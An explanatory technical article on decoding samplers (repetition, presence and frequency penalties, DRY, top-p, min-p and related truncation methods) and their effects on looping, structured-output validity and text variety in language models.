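# Samplers that suppress repetition in language models: effects on output quality and on aligned models

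## How a language model chooses words, and why it repeats itself

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a separate rule, called the sampler, picks one. The sampler may change the probabilities before picking, but it does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

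Language models have long tended to repeat themselves, sometimes copying one sentence until they reach a length limit. Several samplers counter this. Repetition penalties lower the score of tokens that the text already contains. DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") lowers a token's score only if the token would continue a word-for-word repeat of earlier text. Truncation samplers discard unlikely tokens and draw from the rest. XTC ("Exclude Top Choices"), by contrast, sometimes removes the most likely tokens and keeps the least likely of the plausible ones.

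### From scores to words

The model's raw output is a list of logits, one score per token. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that divides every logit. Suppose the text so far is "I love" and the vocabulary holds only four tokens, with these invented logits:

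| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 3 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| it | 2 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| music | 1 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| oranges | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly, but neither changes the tokens' ranking. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, here "you", instead of drawing one at random. Sampling approaches the same result as the temperature approaches zero. With either method, the chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding is still widely used, but *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that each choice is only locally the best, so it can miss a likely continuation that begins with a less likely word.

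### Why models loop

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that choosing the most likely text works badly for open-ended writing. They had GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. By this measure, 73.66% of the texts produced by greedy decoding were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human texts and 0.22% of texts sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities.

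So randomness removes most loops, but the plain samples drifted into nonsense. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, but together they add up to a real chance of a bad pick. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model faced at each step. It was 1.50 for the greedy text, 12.38 for human text and 22.73 for the plain samples, so human text was less predictable than the greedy text but more predictable than the plain samples. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people choose less predictable words than greedy decoding does because they avoid stating the obvious. If so, a better next-word predictor would not fix the problem by itself.

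Low randomness makes repetition come sooner, but real loops seem to be caused mostly by feedback, in which a model's earlier choices affect its later ones. In *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy*, Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026) start from a theorem about stationary random sources, whose statistics stay the same over time. The average wait before a typical sequence of n tokens recurs grows like 2 to the power nH, where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, per token in bits. For ten tokens, the wait is about a thousand tokens at one bit of entropy per token and about a million at two bits. In their analysis of language models, they treat the probabilities at each step as given, which leaves out the feedback.

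Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated a sentence such as "I love oranges" in the context and recorded the probability the model gave each word in every copy, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with almost every further copy until they levelled off, and they rose faster for sentences that were likely to begin with. Greedy decoding suffers most because the sentences it produces start out likely. In the human text that Xu and colleagues checked, a sentence was immediately followed by itself in only 0.02% of cases, so the model did not learn this behaviour by imitating frequent examples. They guess that it learns a shortcut of copying what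 came next when the context matches an earlier passage.

In the same invented example, a few copies of "I love oranges" raise the logit of "oranges" from 0 to 5. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 3.2% to 83.1%. At temperature 2, it reaches only 57.9%. The effect is largest at temperature 0.5, where "oranges" goes from almost impossible (0.2%) to almost certain (97.9%).

The 2019 and 2022 experiments used small models that nobody would deploy today, but newer models show the same effect. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated the measurement on eleven instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 200 copies. By the last copy, the median log-odds of the next loop token were between 6 and 18, depending on the model, a probability of at least 99.7%. These models are still small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about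 the largest commercial ones.

A loop continues only if the model generates every one of its tokens again, so the probability that it continues is the product of the per-token probabilities. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a 99% chance of being repeated, the chance of ten more copies is about 37%. At 99.9% per token, it is about 90%. Some truncation samplers make loops more likely to continue by removing the remaining alternatives to the repeated token.

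How often this happens depends on the task. With the sampler settings the developers recommend, Chen and Wang found loops in none of the prose generations from Qwen3-4B and 7% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. For structured output such as tables, logs and JSON (a format for machine-readable records), the rates were 21% for Qwen and 16% for Llama.

#### Getting in and staying in

Each repetition makes the next more likely, so a loop should be easiest to stop where it begins. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FOCUS & RePAIR*. Their paper is mainly about two training methods for compressed models, but this test used an uncompressed Llama model. They generated 1,000 texts and picked out those in which one repeated phrase dominated. In each, they replaced only the first two tokens of the loop, choosing from the model's own top two candidates, and let the model continue.

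With sampling, the share of degenerate texts fell from 5.9% before the change to 0.7% after it. With greedy decoding, it fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Part of the drop under sampling may be due to chance, since a second draw from the same starting point can miss the loop even without the change. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so its drop is cleaner evidence of the change's effect. However, about two in five of the greedy loops came back or gave way to new ones.

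No sampler can copy this procedure exactly, because a token can be identified as the start of a loop only after the loop has appeared. A sampler that acts during generation must either adjust every token from the start, which changes much text that would never have looped, or wait until some repetition has built up and then intervene strongly enough to overcome the feedback.

#### Where the tendency comes from

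Researchers disagree about the root cause of repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two explanations. The first is the training text, and there is good evidence for it. When researchers trained GPT-2 on portions of data sorted by how repetitive they were, the more repetitive portions produced more repetitive models. The second is copying circuits inside the trained network. Both explanations can be true, since repetition in the data also affects how those circuits form.

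A third explanation is that models learn imperfectly from their training data. The evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave such models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. If the smaller model had learned the larger one's behaviour perfectly, it would have looped equally often, so the researchers attribute the gap to errors in learning.

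To illustrate their argument, suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate something 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% evenly over five options at 14% each. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single move, so a greedy student makes it every time. A higher temperature breaks the loop but does not teach the student which step is right, and the small models' answers were still much longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap, and the same caution applies to any sampler that suppresses loops without changing the model.

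Even a stopgap is useful, because loops waste computing time and memory. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *DharmaOCR*, a company preprint on reading scanned documents, that a looping request runs until it hits the token limit and holds memory that other requests need. In some of their tests, one looping request nearly doubled the computing time for a whole set of requests.

### Two things called repetition

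So far, repetition has meant looping within one text. People also complain that a model is repetitive when it gives nearly the same answer every time. For example, twenty requests for a short story might produce twenty stories about a lighthouse keeper, even if no sentence repeats within any of them.

This second complaint is usually about aligned models. A base model has learned only to predict text. An aligned model has also been trained to follow instructions, match human preferences and refuse harmful requests, in a stage called post-training. When a model's answers narrow to a few typical ones after post-training, this is called mode collapse.

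Which sampler could help depends on whether the repetition is within one text or across separate answers. A repetition penalty, like DRY, works from the tokens already in the context. A new conversation contains none of the earlier stories, so a penalty cannot make the twentieth story differ from the first nineteen. Temperature and XTC change the odds from the first token on, so they can make separate answers more varied. They may also interrupt a loop, though neither checks for one. A study that reports "less repetition" may have measured either kind.

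### Measuring variety

The automatic measures differ in the same way, and each misses something. An n-gram is a run of n tokens or words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. "The cat sat on the cat" has five two-word runs, of which four are different, so its distinct-2 is 0.8. Researchers can compute distinct-n on one text or on many answers pooled together, and the two versions measure different things. Nonsense gets very high scores. Long texts score lower than short ones because words recur, so a sampler that shortens answers will seem to add variety.

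The repeated n-gram rate is one minus the distinct share, usually calculated for each text and then averaged. It has the same problem with length, so Lee and colleagues switched to a length-corrected measure for tasks where answers varied in length. It also counts a name that has to recur the same way as a loop. In the human-written Wikipedia articles that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, the rate for three-token runs was 2.62%, and one of their trained models scored lower, at 2.24%. Reducing the rate below the human level is hardly an improvement.

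Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's answers are to each other. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many n-grams a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each generated text against all the others, so a lower score means more variety. In the tests by Holtzman and colleagues, greedy text scored 0.50, human text 0.31 and plain sampling 0.28. The plain samples were incoherent but still scored as more varied than human writing, so a low score doesn't guarantee quality. Self-BLEU can also miss loops, because a text that repeats a phrase the other texts don't use shares few n-grams with them.

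All three measures capture lexical diversity, the variety of wording. They don't measure semantic diversity, the variety of meaning, so one plot told twenty times in different words would count as twenty different stories.

MAUVE comes closer to measuring meaning. It converts generated and human texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other, and compares how the two sets are distributed. A high score means that the collections look alike. MAUVE needs a suitable set of human texts, depends on the model that makes the embeddings, and combines quality and variety in one number. The score can also fail to reflect loops. Two of the training methods that Lee and colleagues compared both scored 0.73, although a repeated phrase dominated 6.73% of the texts from one and 0.57% from the other. None of these measures can establish that a text is coherent or worth reading,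 so Holtzman and colleagues still had to pay human raters to judge that.

### What the samplers' advocates claim

The most modest claim about these samplers is that they reduce loops and make text better or more varied without much harm elsewhere. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, argue that the older penalties fall short of this because they treat a line break that a chat format requires the same as the first token of a loop. Weidmann also created DRY, so tests by other people are valuable.

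A bolder claim is that samplers recover abilities that alignment training has suppressed. On this view, the aligned model still has the base model's range, but at lower probabilities, and a sampler that reaches past the top choice can bring it back. Whether this can work depends on how much post-training lowered those probabilities. A sampler can reach a good continuation with a probability of 3%, but at a millionth of a percent it can't separate the good continuation from nonsense that is just as likely.

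The third claim, that such samplers weaken alignment, follows from much the same reasoning. If a sampler brings back what post-training made unlikely, that could include answers to harmful requests. There is some evidence that samplers affect refusals. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong repetition penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The garbled version is still a refusal, so a test of this claim has to count harmful answers rather than odd wording.

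## What repetition penalties do to the probabilities

A strong repetition penalty can make a model write "thus" where "that" belongs, because it lowers the score of every token already in the text, even when the token is needed again. Presence and frequency penalties have the same problem, but they subtract from the score instead of dividing it. No-repeat n-gram blocking and DRY act on sequences of tokens, so a word that recurs in a new context keeps its score.

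### Dividing the score

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the repetition penalty together with a model of 1.63 billion parameters. They wanted accurate answers without loops. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a well-trained model makes Canberra the most likely answer but leaves some probability for Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling sometimes picks a wrong city. Greedy decoding picks Canberra every time, but it loops in longer texts. Their compromise was to decode greedily after dividing the logit of every token already generated by a number θ (theta):

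z′ = z / θ

In effect, used tokens get a higher temperature than unused ones. When the penalty θ is 1, the probabilities don't change. Keskar and colleagues found that a value of about 1.2 balanced truthfulness with avoiding repetition, and noted that the method works only if the model's probabilities are already reliable.

The formula has a flaw, because logits can be negative. Dividing −2 by 1.2 gives −1.67, which is a higher score, so the rule makes some used tokens more likely. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, traces the usual remedy to December 2019. Patrick von Platen reported the flaw to Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library, and fixed it by treating the two signs differently:

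z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z · θ if z < 0

Dividing positive scores by a penalty above 1 and multiplying negative scores by it lowers both. Most software that offers a "repetition penalty" uses this version, although the *CTRL* paper does not include the rule for negative scores. *hf transformers repetition penalty* (wassname, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's documentation of the rule. Each used token gets the penalty once, however often it has appeared, and tokens in the prompt count as used. If the prompt contains JSON, the penalty therefore applies to braces and quotation marks before the model has written anything.

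### Subtracting from the score

Presence and frequency penalties subtract a number from the logit. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers who use the company's models, gives the formula for both together:

z′ = z − c · α_frequency − (α_presence if c > 0)

Here c is the number of times the model has already produced the token. The presence penalty stays the same after the first use, while the frequency penalty grows with every use. At temperature 1, subtracting d from a token's logit divides its odds relative to any unpenalised token by e to the power d. A presence penalty of 1 therefore cuts those odds to 37% of their original value, and a penalty of 2 cuts them to 14%. OpenAI suggests values of 0.1 to 1 for reducing repetition somewhat. Values up to 2 suppress it strongly but can noticeably worsen the text, and negative values encourage repetition.

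A presence penalty in this range does little against an established loop. Chen and Wang measured median log-odds of 6 to 18. Subtracting 2 leaves 4 to 16, and a token with log-odds of 4 still has a probability of 98%. A frequency penalty of 0.5 would reduce log-odds of 6 to zero after twelve copies and log-odds of 18 to zero after thirty-six, so it eventually breaks any such loop.

The frequency penalty also builds up on ordinary words. A thousand words of English might contain "the" fifty times. By then, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 has taken 5 off its logit and divided its odds by about 150. As the answer gets longer, the model has to write more awkwardly to avoid common words.

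### When the penalty overturns a correct choice

Suppose the correct next token is the model's first choice, with a positive logit z, and the text already contains it. The runner-up is g points behind, at z − g, and has not appeared yet. Under greedy decoding, the penalty hands the choice to the runner-up when

z / θ < z − g, or equivalently g < z(1 − 1/θ)

If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the runner-up, which is not penalized, has a logit of 8, a penalty of θ = 1.3 lowers the correct token's logit to 7.7, and the model writes the runner-up instead. This happens because the penalty subtracts 10 × (1 − 1/1.3), or about 2.3, which is more than the gap of 2 between the logits. At θ = 1.1, the correct token's logit falls only to 9.1, so it stays ahead.

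If the two most likely tokens have both already appeared and both have positive logits, the repetition penalty divides both logits by the same factor and their order stays the same. The risk of choosing the wrong token is therefore greatest when the correct token has already appeared and its main rival has not.

### An arbitrary zero point

Subtracting 12 from both logits gives −2 and −4. This doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the penalty now multiplies the first logit instead of dividing it, because the logit is negative. At θ = 1.3 it becomes −2.6, which is still well above −4, so the penalty no longer causes the wrong choice.

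The table adds a third pair of logits to the example. The percentages are the probability of the correct token, assuming that the two tokens in each pair are the only candidates, the temperature is 1, and only the correct token has appeared before.

| Logits | No penalty | θ = 1.1 | θ = 1.3 | Presence penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −4 | 88.1% | 85.8% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 10 and 8 | 88.1% | 74.9% | 42.4% | 73.1% |
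| 20 and 18 | 88.1% | 54.5% | 6.8% | 73.1% |

Before the penalty, the three rows describe the same behaviour. Training adjusts a model only through its probabilities, so it doesn't fix where the logits sit relative to zero. Hollows calls this arbitrary offset a gauge, the physics term for a choice that has no observable effect, and calls the penalty's reliance on it gauge dependence. Presence and frequency penalties don't have this problem, because subtracting a fixed amount has the same effect wherever zero lies.

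The share of already used tokens with positive logits varies widely between models. It was 17% in GPT-2, 52% in GPT-2 Large and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for programming. A penalty of 1.3 therefore mostly multiplies these tokens' logits in GPT-2 and almost always divides them in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

To isolate the effect, Hollows ran each of five models twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Each run used greedy decoding to continue 200 Wikipedia passages by 200 tokens each, giving 40,000 positions to compare per model. The two runs matched at every position without a penalty and with a presence penalty of 1. With a repetition penalty of θ = 1.3, they differed at 58% of positions in GPT-2 and at 92% to 96% in the other four models.

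Most of the differences counted in these percentages follow from a single early change. The constant changed one token, typically between the fourth and the tenth (around the 62nd in GPT-2), and once two texts have diverged, nearly all their later tokens differ anyway. The percentages also don't measure quality, since a different token in prose isn't necessarily a worse one.

But the constant also changes how strong the penalty is. Hollows scored the penalised texts by the model's unpenalised probabilities. Over 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a penalty of 1.3 lowered the log-probability by 235 nats (a unit of log-probability) with the original logits, but by only 57 nats after Hollows shifted the logits so their median was zero. A penalty value recommended for one model may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

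### Damage to JSON and code

Code and JSON require repeated tokens. JSON uses the same braces, commas and quotation marks throughout, and the penalty lowers their scores just as it lowers the scores of tokens in a looping phrase.

Hollows first checked the formula for overturned choices on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using a 7-billion-parameter code model called StarCoder2 and values of θ from 1.1 to 1.5. The formula applied at 48,919 positions, where the first choice had already been used and had a positive logit, and the runner-up was unused. It predicted which choices would change with 99.9% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the choices that changed and those that did not. This accuracy is unsurprising because the formula is simple algebra. The more informative result is that the penalty changed the choice at 27,720 of those positions, or 57%.

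Hollows found that repetition penalties do not disrupt the model's most confident choices first, contrary to the initial hypothesis. A confident choice usually has a large lead over the runner-up, so a penalty is less likely to push it out of first place.

Hollows tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on writing JSON objects to fit 200 real-world schemas, which specify the fields an object must have and their types. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Most of the valid outputs at 1.3 came from nearly empty schemas that required no fields, so there were few delimiters to get wrong. For schemas with more content, the rate must have been below 23%.

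A repetition penalty of 1.1 left JSON almost intact but made code worse. On HumanEval, it reduced the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved from 59% to 47%. Code may have suffered more because programs have to reuse variable names exactly as well as punctuation, and because a well-formed program can still compute the wrong answer.

All of these tests used greedy decoding. Random sampling could cause errors at lower penalties, because a penalised token can remain the most probable and still not be sampled. In the example with logits of 10 and 8, the correct token is still the more probable one at θ = 1.1, but the chance of sampling the other token rises from 12% to 25%.

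#### The same rule in other software

Hollows repeated the JSON test in two other programs for running models. At θ = 1.3, the valid share was 24% in vLLM and 29% in llama.cpp, close to the 23% in Hugging Face's library. With llama.cpp's default setting, which penalises only tokens that appeared among the last 64, validity dropped to 12%. Hollows attributes the drop to the short window, which concentrates the penalty on recent tokens that, in a long JSON object, are largely the punctuation required next.

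A survey of source code found the same rule in twelve more programs. Hollows did not test those programs, but they should behave the same way because they use the same arithmetic. Each has its own copy of the code, so each would need a separate correction. A llama.cpp user pointed out the conflict with softmax in 2023, but the report was closed as stale.

The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes a redesigned penalty, recent frontier chat models mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding. If so, the problem mainly affects people who run smaller models and raise the penalty to stop them from looping.

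### Penalising probabilities instead of logits

The dependence on an arbitrary constant has a simple cure, which is to turn the logits into log-probabilities before applying the penalty. The constant then drops out. A log-probability is never above zero, so the rule always multiplies, and multiplying log p by θ is the same as raising the probability to a power:

p → p^θ, after which all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one

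Hugging Face's library applies the repetition penalty to log-probabilities in beam search, a method that extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. In greedy decoding and ordinary sampling, it penalises the raw logits. The same penalty setting therefore changes the probabilities differently depending on the decoding method.

With normalisation, the valid share of JSON at θ = 1.3 returned to 97%. In code from StarCoder2, the share of tokens at which the penalty changed a delimiter fell from 13.9% to 0.17%. These gains look impressive, but the normalised rule is also much weaker at the same θ. In the example of a correct token at 88.1%, a normalised penalty of 1.3 reduces the probability only to 87.7%. To overturn the choice, θ has to exceed

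log p(runner-up) / log p(first choice)

which is about 17 here. As the first choice approaches certainty, the required value grows without limit. In GPT-2's loops it ran into the thousands.

Hollows tested values of θ up to 10 on seven models to find the normalised penalty that reduced repetition as much as a given ordinary penalty. Matching an ordinary θ of 1.1 took a normalised θ between 1.74 and 6.63 on six models, and no tested value matched it on the seventh. For an ordinary θ of 1.3, no tested value matched on six of the seven models. The normalised penalty leaves JSON intact largely because it can't suppress repetition as strongly as the ordinary penalty does when it breaks JSON.

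The advantage mostly vanishes when the two rules are compared at equal strength, which is a fairer test. At gentle matched settings, the solve rates on HumanEval were equal. At the setting equivalent to 1.1, the solve rate was 53% with the normalised rule and 47% with the ordinary one. But Hollows had matched the two on prose, and on code the normalised rule suppressed only three-quarters as much repetition, which could account for the difference. In open-ended writing there was no significant difference, although with only 16 prompts the test could have missed one. The main gain from normalising is that the penalty no longer depends on an arbitrary constant, though its strength still needs tuning for each model.

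For stronger suppression, Hollows recommends subtractive penalties and classes them as immune to both the gauge problem and the corruption of structured output. The claim about structured output is too strong. Subtraction has a predictable effect, but it still penalizes a required comma for the commas before it. After thirty commas, a frequency penalty of 0.1 has lowered the comma's logit by 3, enough to overturn a lead of 2.

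### Sparing the repetition a text needs

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, recommends conservative settings for all these penalties, because strong ones can damage names such as "New York", function names in code, quotations and the recurring fields in structured output. The penalties work from a list of tokens already used, and that list doesn't show which repeats are mistakes.

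One workaround is to exempt certain tokens from the penalty. NovelAI's *Repetition Penalty Whitelist*, a help page from a service for writing fiction with language models, lists commas, colons, quotation marks, line breaks, digits, articles, several pronouns and the common forms of "be" and "have". The list suits stories better than structured data, since it leaves out the braces that JSON needs. It also can't include names, which differ from one story to the next.

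Fan, Ma and Li (2027), in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, a preprint dated for a forthcoming conference, compare each token's count with the count one would expect. Suppose a token normally makes up a share p of all text and has appeared m times among the last n tokens. They treat each token as a toss of a biased coin. If the number of heads in n + 1 tosses is known to be either m or m + 1, the chance that it is m + 1 is

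f(m) = p / (p + (1 − p)(m + 1) / (n + 1 − m))

The rule multiplies the token's probability by R = f(m) / f(np), where m is the token's observed count and np is its expected count. A token that normally makes up 1% of text but has appeared ten times in the last hundred tokens gets R = 0.23, which cuts its probability by more than three-quarters. A token that normally makes up half the text and has appeared 51 times in the last hundred gets R = 0.98, which is almost no penalty. The rule applies only to tokens whose count would be unlikely by chance, with a suggested cut-off of 1 in 128.

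This would avoid penalizing "the" while still penalizing a rare word that keeps coming back. But it would also penalize a character's name, which is rare in general text and frequent in its own story. Fan and colleagues also tested the correction in a model's output layer, not in a sampler. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model until its output collapsed into a fixed template, then added the correction during further training. The rate of repeated two-token runs fell from 0.073 to nearly zero, which is probably lower than in human writing.

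### Blocking repeated sequences

Another approach, no-repeat n-gram blocking, acts on repeated sequences rather than single tokens. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that human-written summaries of news articles almost never contain the same three-token sequence twice. During beam search, they set a token's probability to zero if it would complete a three-token sequence already in the summary (n = 3).

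The rule stops exact loops completely and still allows "the" wherever the preceding words are new. It suited the task because the summaries in one of the two datasets averaged only 53 tokens. In a long text it is harsh, because a name that takes three tokens can appear only once, however high a probability the model assigns to repeating it.

### How DRY works

DRY replaces the outright ban with a penalty that grows as the copied passage gets longer. NovelAI's *Advanced* help page describes a similar method, the Phrase Repetition Penalty, in which the first token of a recurring sentence gets no penalty, the second gets a penalty and the third gets a larger one.

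At each step, DRY finds the earlier places where the text's last token occurs. From each place it counts backwards to see how many tokens match the end of the current text, then notes which token came next. If a candidate token followed several such matches, the longest one counts. When that match has a length n of at least L, the rule is

z′ = z − λβ^(n−L)

L is the allowed length, λ (lambda) sets the size of the smallest penalty, and β (beta) sets how fast the penalty grows. *Don't Repeat Yourself* formally defines the penalty as starting when the match reaches L, but its main text describes it as starting one token later, when the match exceeds L.

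Suppose a story reads "The old man closed the door. Then the old man closed", and each word is one token. The last three tokens, "old man closed", match the first sentence, but the match extends no further back because "The" and "the" are different tokens. The earlier sentence continued with "the", so the sampler penalizes "the" for a match of length three. Every other token keeps its score, and the penalty on "the" ends once the text continues.

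The *DRY* option in text-generation-webui, a program for running models on one's own computer, originally set β to 1.75 and L to 2. The table uses those values with λ = 0.8. The last column shows how the penalty changes the probability of a token that had a 99.9% chance of continuing the loop, if no other token is penalized.

| Match length | Penalty | Probability of continuing the loop |
|---|---|---|
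| 2 | 0.8 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 93.2% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 35.5% |
| 7 | 13.1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 70.4 | effectively 0 |

DRY has almost no effect for the first few tokens of a repeated sequence, then becomes overwhelming within two or three more. At a match length of 8 the penalty is 23, which exceeds 18, the highest median log-odds that Chen and Wang found in established loops. Because DRY subtracts its penalty from the logit, the choice of zero point doesn't affect it.

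The same growth makes long exact copies nearly impossible, including legitimate ones. If a user asks for a twenty-word quotation from a document in the prompt, a ten-token match subtracts 70 from the score of the correct next word, just as it would in a loop, because the formula doesn't test whether a copy is wanted. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports less looping and less harm to formatting in its benchmarks than with the older penalties.

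#### Sequence breakers

DRY protects formatting with sequence breakers, tokens at which the backward count stops. The original breakers were the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves.

In a chat transcript, every turn by one speaker might begin with a line break, "Alice" and a colon. Without breakers, the line break and "Alice" would make a match of two, and the colon would get a penalty on every turn. With breakers, the count stops at the line break, so it reaches only one after "Alice". It is zero after the colon, so Alice can also start two turns with the same word without a penalty. Long names are only partly protected. If a name takes five tokens, the last two or three get small penalties each time it recurs.

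Breakers also keep DRY from stopping some loops. Suppose a model keeps writing "I love oranges." on new lines. Each line break resets the count, so with the settings above, "oranges" gets a penalty of 0.8 and the full stop gets 1.4, the highest in the line. If each token had a 99.9% chance of repeating before the penalties, another copy of the whole line would still be about 99% likely. In lines longer than six or seven tokens, the match would grow long enough for the penalty to break the loop, unless colons or quotation marks reset the count. JSON contains many of both, and Chen and Wang found that structured output loops more often than prose.

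Removing the breakers would close this gap. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that without them, looping fell slightly further, but structural tokens received unwarranted penalties more than 23 times as often.

#### Repeats in other words

DRY only counts exact token matches, so a single changed word resets the count. After "The old man closed the door", DRY lowers the score of "closed" when the text again reaches "The old man", but "shut" keeps its full score. The model can then write "The old man shut the door", which repeats the same information. If anything, the penalty pushes the model toward this kind of rewording. A passage that changes every fifth word never matches more than four tokens in a row, so the penalty never exceeds 2.5.

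Sebastian Raschka points out that n-gram blocking can stop a model from copying its exact words but still let it repeat the same ideas. Scores that count n-grams don't detect this repetition either, so a model that switches from copying its sentences to paraphrasing them will seem to have improved.

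## What truncation and the exclusion of top choices do to the probabilities

Unlike DRY and the older penalties, truncation samplers and XTC use only the model's probabilities for the next token.

Suppose a story has reached "She opened the box and found a", and the model has only six candidates for the next word, with these invented probabilities:

| letter | key | ring | map | spider | tooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
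| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

### How truncation samplers choose what to keep

A truncation sampler picks a set A of allowed tokens, sets every other token's probability to zero, and rescales the rest so they add up to one:

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), where the sum runs over the tokens y in A

The samplers differ in how they choose A. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 3 keeps "letter", "key" and "ring". It keeps three tokens even when one has almost all the probability, or when hundreds would make sense.

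Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total P:

Σ p(x) ≥ P

At P = 0.8, "letter" and "key" together reach only 0.70, so "ring" stays too and brings the total to 0.82. After rescaling, the three words have probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%.

Min-p compares each token with the most probable one. As Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it, a token stays if

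p(x) ≥ m · p_max

At m = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.045, so min-p keeps five words and removes only "tooth". When the model spreads probability more evenly across words, p_max falls and so does the cut-off. Researchers disagree about whether min-p produces better text than top-p.

Eta sampling, from Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, keeps a token if

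p(x) > η, where η = min(ε, √ε · e^(−H))

Here H is the entropy of the distribution in nats, about 1.46 for the six words. With the suggested ε of about 0.0009, eta sampling keeps all six. The cut-off drops below ε only when H exceeds 3.5 nats, roughly the entropy of 33 equally likely tokens.

Locally typical sampling avoids words that are too predictable as well as words that are too surprising. It measures each token's surprise as −log p(x), sorts the tokens by how far their surprise is from the entropy,

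|H + log p(x)|

and takes them in that order until their probabilities add up to P. In the example "key" comes first, then "ring", then "letter" by a tiny margin. At P = 0.8 the sampler keeps the same three words as top-p. At P = 0.3 it keeps only "key" and "ring", and so removes the most probable word.

Top-nσ works on the logits. It keeps a token if

z(x) ≥ z_max − nσ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits. With n = 1, it keeps "letter" and "key".

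### Two defences of cutting the tail

Language models predict text well by the usual measures, so it is odd that changing their probabilities improves what they write. Hewitt and colleagues explain this by treating the model's distribution as a mixture:

p_model = λ · p_true + (1 − λ) · q

Here q is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. Training penalises a model by −log p for each word that occurs, and this penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training pushes the model to leave a little probability on every word. This is called smoothing. It helps when the model scores unexpected text but harms the text the model generates, because sampling sometimes picks a word that has probability only because of the smoothing. On this view, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing by recovering the set of words with nonzero probability under p_true.

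If smoothing supplies at most 20% of the total probability, spread evenly over 50,000 words, it gives each word at most 4 in a million. A word with a probability of 4% must therefore be a real option, so a sampler shouldn't remove it. But when the model spreads its probability over many words, even real options can be very unlikely, so the cut-off should fall as the entropy rises.

Top-p violates the first principle. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 leaves "Trump" as the only possible next word. In a repetition loop, top-p likewise raises the repeated token's probability to 100% once it passes the threshold. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by repeating the last three tokens of a prompt five more times. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of its continuations with top-p and in 26% with eta sampling.

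Hewitt and colleagues assume that the mixture describes neural networks, but they did not observe it inside one. They say their most tenuous assumption is probably that high-entropy distributions contain less smoothing. Their clearest demonstration uses an older kind of model that counts five-word sequences, and they added the smoothing to it themselves. The model's output became nonsense as soon as it sampled a word from outside the sequences in its training data.

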